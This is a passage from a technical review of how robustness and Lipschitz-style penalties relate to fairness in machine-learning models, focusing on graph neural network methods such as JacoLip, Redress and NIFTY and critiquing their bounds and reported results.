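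Most of the newer work still compares classes, which are the answers a model can give, such as "cat" or "car". *GF-Score* (2026) lists several training methods from 2025 and 2026 that aim to equalize robustness between classes. It also adds a way to measure certified gaps between classes for any model without attacking or retraining it, which suits an auditor who cannot retrain a vendor's model. But a protected group usually includes people from every class, so these results give a reason to check whether robust training widens gaps between groups such as men and women, but don't show that it does.

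### Robustness to word substitution

The evidence is more favourable for text models. In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to keep their predictions when similar words replace the original ones. They trained a convolutional network with interval bound propagation, which computes an upper limit on the loss over all allowed substitutions and minimizes it during training. They trained BERT with SAFER, a form of randomized smoothing that replaces words at random. Both experiments used the same two collections of texts that Krishna and colleagues used for prediction sensitivity.

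The unfairness measure adds up how far each group's true positive rate is from the overall rate. For the toxic comments, it also adds the same sum for false positive rates. In the table, the task score is accuracy for biographies and the area under the ROC curve for comments. Each cell lists the results of ordinary training, robust training, and robust training that also allows swaps such as "he" for "she".

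| Model and data | Task score | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, comments | 0.957, 0.913, 0.947 | 0.508, 0.184, 0.237 |
| BERT, comments | 0.914, 0.918, 0.968 | 0.553, 0.286, 0.347 |
| Convolutional, biographies | 0.787, 0.743, 0.749 | 0.131, 0.127, 0.104 |
| BERT, biographies | 0.796, 0.744, 0.761 | 0.148, 0.134, 0.097 |

Robust training cut unfairness by about half or more for the comments. For the biographies, it barely reduced unfairness and lowered accuracy by four to five points. Interval bound propagation was fairer than other methods of reducing bias only on the comments, although Pruksachatkun and colleagues write that it was fairer on both data sets. On the biographies, its unfairness was 0.127, compared with 0.106 to 0.118 for the three methods designed to reduce bias. Adding the gender swaps lowered its unfairness to 0.104.

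Adding those swaps made the models fairer on the biographies but less fair on the comments. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the list of swaps covers only male and female words, while the comments also mention sexual orientation and transgender and non-binary people. If so, making a model less sensitive to one set of words does little for groups identified by other words.

The measure of unfairness can also fall because a classifier detects less. If a filter catches 80% of toxic comments about one group and 60% about another, the gap is 20 points. A stricter threshold that halves both rates also halves the gap, although the rate for the first group is still a third higher. Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never detects anything would appear perfectly fair. For the convolutional network, robust training cut the sum for false positive rates from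 0.197 to 0.005. Each group's actual rates would be needed to tell how much of that drop came from flagging fewer comments.

### When lower sensitivity makes a model fairer

Lowering sensitivity helps most when training reduces a model's response to a particular difference that should not matter. In the word-rating task of Yurochkin and colleagues, for example, training against changes of name almost eliminated the gap between groups. A general Jacobian penalty is less well suited because it discourages dependence on debts as much as dependence on names. A value of $\lambda$ large enough to remove the model's dependence on names may also ruin its useful dependence on debts.

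Average outcomes are harder to equalize by lowering sensitivity. A lower Lipschitz constant tightens the earthmover-distance bound on the gap between two groups' average scores. But if the developer lowers the constant by shrinking every score, and the lender lowers the approval threshold in proportion, no decision changes. The bound is useful only when the score itself is the outcome or when the margins stay the same.

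A penalty can also harm one group more than another even when the same rule applies to everyone. Suppose the correct score depends on a feature with slope 1 in group A and slope 3 in group B, the feature has variance 1 in both, and the model can fit a separate slope for each. Minimizing the squared error plus 0.1 times the squared slope shrinks both slopes by 9%. This adds a mean squared error of 0.008 in group A and 0.074 in group B, nine times as much, because the added error grows with the square of the correct slope. If B makes up 2% of the population, the average added error is 0.0096, close to the figure for A alone. To detect the harm to B, a developer has to compute each group's error separately, before and after adding the penalty.

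## A detailed case: Jacobian penalties for fairness in graph neural networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about linked people or things, such as the members of a social network. In *Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness* (2024), Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi train such networks with a Jacobian penalty, a method they call JacoLip. JacoLip raised a fairness score in almost all their tests. But the number it penalizes is not an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and even a valid bound would not guarantee the kind of fairness they measured.

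### The Jacobian of a graph network

A graph consists of nodes, such as loan applicants, and edges that link pairs of nodes. Each node has its own list of features. A typical layer combines a node's values with those of its neighbours:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(W_a\, h_i^{(l)} + W_n \sum_{k \in \mathcal N(i)} h_k^{(l)}\Big).$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ holds the features of node $i$, $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU. After two layers, a node's output also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

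The Jacobian therefore has a block $J_{ik}$ for every pair of nodes, containing the derivatives of node $i$'s outputs with respect to node $k$'s features. The diagonal block $J_{ii}$ contains only the derivatives with respect to node $i$'s own features. In Coauthor-CS, a graph of 18,333 researchers with 6,805 features each and 15 possible classes, one diagonal block has about 100,000 entries. The full Jacobian has about 34 trillion entries, though most are zero in a shallow network.

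Suppose a lender's network has one layer, which scores an applicant by averaging the incomes of the applicant and nine neighbours. If only the applicant's income falls by 1, the score falls by 0.1. If a local factory closes and all ten incomes fall by 1, the score falls by 1. The derivative of the score with respect to the applicant's own income is therefore a tenth of the score's response when all ten incomes change together.

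### Fairness as agreement between rankings

Applying the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues requires choosing a constant that relates distances between people to distances between outputs. *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this choice by comparing rankings. For each node, it ranks all the others by similarity, once according to the input and once according to the predictions. The predictions are fair if the two rankings agree for every node.

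The input similarities must come from outside the model, ideally from experts. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues used either the cosine similarity between two nodes' features or a structural measure, the Jaccard similarity. The Jaccard similarity is usually the number of neighbours two nodes share divided by the number of distinct neighbours they have in total.

They score the agreement with NDCG@10, a measure from search engine research. In its common form, it adds up the input similarities of the ten nodes whose predictions are most similar to a given node's, with less weight for lower positions. It then divides by the highest sum that any ten nodes could give. For a list of two, the weights are 1 and 0.63. If the other nodes have input similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model ranks the 0.5 node first and the 0.1 node second, the score is $(0.5 + 0.063)/(0.9 + 0.315)$, or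 46%.

Sorting has no useful gradient, so their training method, Redress, works with pairs. Seen from node $i$, it turns the predicted similarities $s_{ij}$ and $s_{im}$ into a probability that $j$ is closer than $m$,

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (s_{ij} - s_{im})}},$$

and penalizes it for disagreeing with the correct order. A pair counts for more if swapping its members would change NDCG@10 more. Redress considers only the ten nodes that the model currently ranks highest, which leaves 45 pairs per node instead of 168 million on Coauthor-CS.

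A ranking does not measure the size of a difference. Suppose two nearly identical applicants have approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and everyone else is below 0.05. Each of the two is still the other's closest match, so the top of both rankings is correct despite the gap of 0.4. *GFairHint* (2023) points out that rankings are also uninformative when experts label pairs only as "similar" or "not similar", because many nodes then tie.

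A good ranking score is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of individual fairness. In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024), each of the three methods for individual fairness did best on the measure it was designed to improve. Redress generally had the best NDCG@10 but ran out of memory on two of the seven data sets.

### How JacoLip works

Jia and colleagues start from a theorem about a network with $L$ layers:

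$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \max_j \prod_{l=1}^{L} F_l\, \big\| [\mathcal J(h^l)]_j \big\|_\infty .$$

For each node $j$ and layer $l$, the vector $[\mathcal J(h^l)]_j$ lists the gradient norms of the layer's outputs. Multiplying the largest of these norms by the number of outputs $F_l$ gives one factor per layer, and the product of these factors over all layers gives one value per node. The bound is the largest of these values.

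The product can become very loose in a deep network, so for training they differentiate the whole network at once:

1. For each node $i$, find the diagonal block $J_{ii}$.
2. Take the Euclidean norm of each row. This gives a matrix of derivative norms with one row per node and one column per output.
3. Take the Euclidean norm of each row of that matrix, which equals the Frobenius norm of $J_{ii}$.
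4. Keep the largest value over all nodes, multiply it by a strength $\mu$, and add it to the ordinary loss.

The Jacobian penalties in the previous section average over the training records. JacoLip takes the maximum over nodes, so only the node with the largest norm affects the penalty's gradient in each update.

SGC, one of the networks tested, is linear. It averages features over nearby nodes and multiplies the result by one weight matrix $W$. If the penalty uses raw scores, each diagonal block is $W$ times a number that depends only on the graph, so the penalty is a fixed multiple of $\|W\|_F$. In that case, JacoLip only limits the size of the weights, much like weight decay. SGC with carefully tuned weight decay would be a useful comparison, but the published tables don't include it.

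### Results

The table gives accuracy and NDCG@10, both in percent, for feature similarity. ACM links papers through citations, and the other two graphs link researchers who have coauthored papers. GCN, the graph convolutional network, is the standard nonlinear design.

| Graph and network | No fairness method | JacoLip | Redress | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, GCN | 72.5 / 47.3 | 72.4 / 49.8 | 71.8 / 49.1 | 71.9 / 53.6 |
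| ACM, SGC | 68.4 / 55.8 | 73.8 / 62.0 | 67.2 / 58.6 | 72.4 / 69.2 |
| Coauthor-CS, GCN | 90.6 / 50.8 | 90.7 / 55.4 | 90.7 / 55.0 | 90.6 / 68.2 |
| Coauthor-CS, SGC | 87.5 / 74.0 | 90.2 / 74.6 | 90.0 / 76.6 | 90.1 / 77.0 |
| Coauthor-Physics, GCN | 94.8 / 34.8 | 94.6 / 37.3 | 94.6 / 43.6 | 94.5 / 49.4 |
| Coauthor-Physics, SGC | 94.5 / 49.6 | 94.2 / 50.7 | 94.3 / 53.4 | 93.3 / 59.2 |

Jia and colleagues also predicted links in three social networks, which makes 24 comparisons across graphs, neural networks and similarity measures. JacoLip by itself raised NDCG@10 in all 24, and adding it to Redress raised the score in 23. The exception was structural similarity on Facebook, where one neural network's score fell from 33.5 to 31.6.

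The raw scores are more reliable than the printed percentage changes. The preprint, *Promoting Fairness in GNNs* by Jia and Zhang (2023), gives the rise from 34.83 to 49.37 on Coauthor-Physics as 4.17%, when it is 41.75%. The conference version corrects this, but still gives a rise in accuracy from 90.59 to 90.68 as 0.90% instead of 0.10%. Percentages can also make small gains look large. For structural similarity on Coauthor-Physics, a 19% gain is a rise from 1.57 to 1.87 out of 100.

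It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. The scores and standard deviations for the unmodified networks and for Redress are identical to those reported by Dong and colleagues. Jia and colleagues therefore probably copied them instead of training those networks again, and any difference in the training setup could account for part of the gain.

Their test of different penalty strengths adds to this doubt. For a GCN on Coauthor-CS, NDCG@10 was 50.8 without the penalty, 68.3 at $\mu = 0.0001$ and still 66.3 at $\mu = 0.000001$, although Jia and colleagues write that the scores approach those of the original network as $\mu$ falls. The results with a penalty resemble those for JacoLip and Redress combined, so the Redress loss may explain some of the difference, but Redress alone scored only 55.0. On structural similarity, the score at the weakest penalty was close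 to the original, at 19.4 compared with 18.3.

JacoLip's penalty does not use the similarity measure, so both fairness tests could use the same trained network. But SGC with JacoLip on ACM has an accuracy of 73.8 in the feature test and 69.3 in the structural test, so the two fairness scores must come from different networks, probably trained with different values of $\mu$.

The choice of network mattered more than either fairness method. On all three graphs in the table and for both similarity measures, SGC without a fairness method had a higher NDCG@10 than GCN with both JacoLip and Redress, and was at most 3.7 percentage points less accurate. A developer who wants predictions to preserve rankings should therefore try a simpler network first.

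### What the penalty measures

The penalized number is only a sampled estimate, although Jia and colleagues call it a Lipschitz bound. If the input is the features of the whole graph, all of the derivatives come from a single input. The number is not a reliable lower bound either, because the penalty uses Frobenius norms.

Leaving out the neighbours is a more basic problem. In the averaging network, each diagonal block is 0.1, but if every node has nine neighbours, the whole network's Lipschitz constant is 1, because raising everyone's income by the same amount raises every score by that amount.

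The layerwise theorem has the same flaw, since its proof applies each layer to one node's features at a time. For the averaging network, the formula gives 0.1, which is below the true constant. For two such layers it gives $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, which is too low even for a node's response to its own feature. The first layer passes a tenth of a change to the node itself and to each of its nine neighbours, and the second passes a tenth of each of those ten changes back to the node, so the true response is $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. In wider layers, the factors $F_l$ make the product larger, which can hide the error.

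In an appendix, Jia and colleagues defend using diagonal blocks by arguing that a global constant is NP-hard to compute even for a two-layer network. But that result applies to the maximum over all inputs. At a given input, power iteration can estimate the response to everyone's features without building the full Jacobian.

They also argue that individual fairness is about similar nodes, and treat the difference between two similar nodes as a small change to one node's features. This overlooks that two nodes can have identical features but different neighbours. In the averaging network, suppose two applicants both have an income of 1, but one has nine neighbours with income 0 and the other has nine with income 1. Their scores are 0.1 and 1. A lender's customers might well object to this gap, but no limit on the applicants' own derivatives can prevent it.

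The code in the appendix computes yet another quantity. For each class, it adds up the outputs of all nodes before differentiating, so the result for node $k$ is the effect of $k$'s features on that sum. In the averaging network this gives 1 instead of 0.1. The code therefore includes effects on the neighbours' outputs, but positive and negative effects on different nodes can cancel. Anyone who reuses JacoLip needs to decide whether to follow the formula or the code.

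Jia and colleagues also write that the method needs only first derivatives. Like any Jacobian penalty, however, it needs double backpropagation to affect the weights. It still added little time in their test on the Facebook dataset, where a training step took 0.297 seconds instead of 0.284.

### Why a small constant does not preserve rankings

Even the exact Lipschitz constant would not determine whether rankings agree. Jia and colleagues state that the ranking loss is proportional to a Lipschitz term, but they do not prove it, and a three-point example refutes a general link. Suppose a model maps the inputs 0, 1 and 2 to the outputs 0, 0.01 and 0.001. The largest ratio of output change to input change is 0.01, so the Lipschitz constant is small, but the first point's nearest neighbour changes from the second point in the input to the third in the output.

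Rankings depend on relative distances, while the Lipschitz constant depends on absolute ones, so shrinking every output lowers the constant without changing any ranking.

A guarantee would also need a lower limit on how much outputs differ. Suppose the output distance $D$ satisfies $m\,d \le D \le L\,d$ for every pair, where $d$ is the input distance and $m$ is positive. If $j$ is closer to $i$ than $k$ is, and $d(i,k)$ is more than $L/m$ times $d(i,j)$, then

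$$D(i,j) \le L\,d(i,j) < m\,d(i,k) \le D(i,k),$$

so the order survives. In the three-point example, $L/m = 0.01/0.0005 = 20$, and the guarantee covers only points whose distances differ by a factor of more than 20. JacoLip lowers a stand-in for $L$ but does nothing to keep $m$ from falling too.

In the extreme case of a constant model, all nodes tie and the ranking disappears. The experiments show a similar effect. For the GCN on Coauthor-CS, NDCG@10 fell from 50.8 without the penalty to 37.7 at $\mu = 0.1$, the strongest setting. InFoRM, a method built on the Lipschitz condition, lowered NDCG@10 in 16 of the 24 comparisons.

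Jia and colleagues also trained with a more rigorous bound, using the bound propagation of Shi and colleagues, but this did not improve the results either. On Facebook it gave an NDCG@10 of 27.4 for feature similarity, the same as JacoLip, and 22.9 for structural similarity, against JacoLip's 30.9. Each training step took about eleven times as long. The case for JacoLip therefore rests on its measured scores, not on the theorem.

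### NIFTY: limiting weights and switching attributes

*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) tests a more concrete property, whether a prediction changes when someone's protected attribute changes. Its method, NIFTY, divides the matrix $W_a$ in each layer by its spectral norm. It also creates altered copies of the graph during training, some with a switched protected attribute and others with noisy features or missing edges. An extra loss term pushes each person's representation, the list of numbers from the last layer, to be nearly the same in the original and altered graphs.

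Their theorem states that switching a binary attribute changes a person's representation by at most the product of the norms of the $W_a$ matrices, which is 1 after the division. The proof drops the term for the neighbours on the grounds that training removes few edges, but this term matters even when no edge changes.

Consider an example with two linked people and two layers, each with $W_a = 1$, $W_n = 10$ and all units on. Switching the first person's attribute from 0 to 1 raises that person's first-layer value by 1 and the neighbour's by 10. The first person's second-layer value then rises by $1 \times 1 + 10 \times 10 = 101$, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 1. Even a valid limit of 1 would not prove fairness, because a change of that size can still reverse a decision.

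The experiments used records of bank clients, criminal defendants and credit card holders, with links between similar people. The protected attributes were gender, race and age, respectively. The table gives results, in percent, before and after adding NIFTY. The group gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Data and network | Predictions that change when the attribute is switched | AUROC | Group gap |
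|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, GCN | 21.4 → 1.1 | 74.0 → 70.3 | 41.9 → 15.1 |
| Recidivism, GCN | 9.0 → 0.8 | 86.5 → 81.4 | 8.5 → 3.2 |
| Recidivism, Infomax | 6.3 → 0.6 | 89.2 → 79.7 | 7.4 → 4.0 |
| Recidivism, GraphSAGE | 6.4 → 0.5 | 91.3 → 92.4 | 1.8 → 6.4 |
| Credit default, GCN | 2.0 → 0.6 | 73.0 → 71.9 | 10.8 → 12.4 |

NIFTY made predictions much less sensitive to the switch in every case. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it does this without sacrificing predictive performance, but Infomax lost almost ten points of AUROC on the recidivism data. For GraphSAGE, the group gap more than tripled even as results on the switch test improved.

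They also tried each half of the method alone, using a GCN on the recidivism data. Normalizing the weights reduced the share of changed predictions from 9.0% to 2.6% and lowered AUROC to 80.0. Training on altered copies reduced the share to 1.6% and kept AUROC at 84.8. Training directly on altered copies thus improved fairness more than Lipschitz normalization did, with less loss of AUROC. Using both reduced the share to 0.8%, but the results varied enough between runs that this further gain is uncertain.

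The switch test changes one person's attribute but leaves their neighbours and links unchanged, even though someone's gender or race may have influenced who their friends are. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) describes a later method, GEAR, which generates altered graphs that account for such causal interactions with the neighbourhood.

### SFG and other later work

A Lipschitz bound can also make fairness training more stable. Some methods for group fairness pit a graph network against a generator that learns to mask information about protected attributes, and the changing masks can make training unstable. In *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of such a system. Their method, SFG, adjusts one block of weights at a time and moves them back within the bound whenever they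 violate it. It also drops some nodes that the network overfits when trained for fairness.

Chen and colleagues report that, on three data sets, SFG trains more stably than other adversarial methods and achieves better fairness and accuracy. The bound limits how strongly the system can fluctuate, but a network could satisfy it and still reach the same large gap between groups in every training run. The evidence for fairness therefore again comes from the measured gaps.

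Much of the other recent work concerns the similarity measure. *FairExpand* (2025) points out that earlier methods for individual fairness on graphs, including Redress and InFoRM, assume that the similarity of every pair of nodes is known, and it addresses the case where only some similarities are available. JacoLip can train without similarities, but testing its effect on rankings still requires them. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues start from tables of personal data and construct a graph whose links encode the fairness constraints, so a developer can use graph methods even when the data records no connections between people.

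*Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with comparing methods by Lipschitz-style tests. If an auditor uses distances inside each model to decide which people count as similar, the auditor applies a different test to each model, and the models' ranking can change. The paper studies networks that learn several tasks at once, but the same problem could arise with graph networks, because training them also changes the distances between representations. Dong and colleagues and Jia and colleagues avoid it by fixing the similarities from the input data before training.
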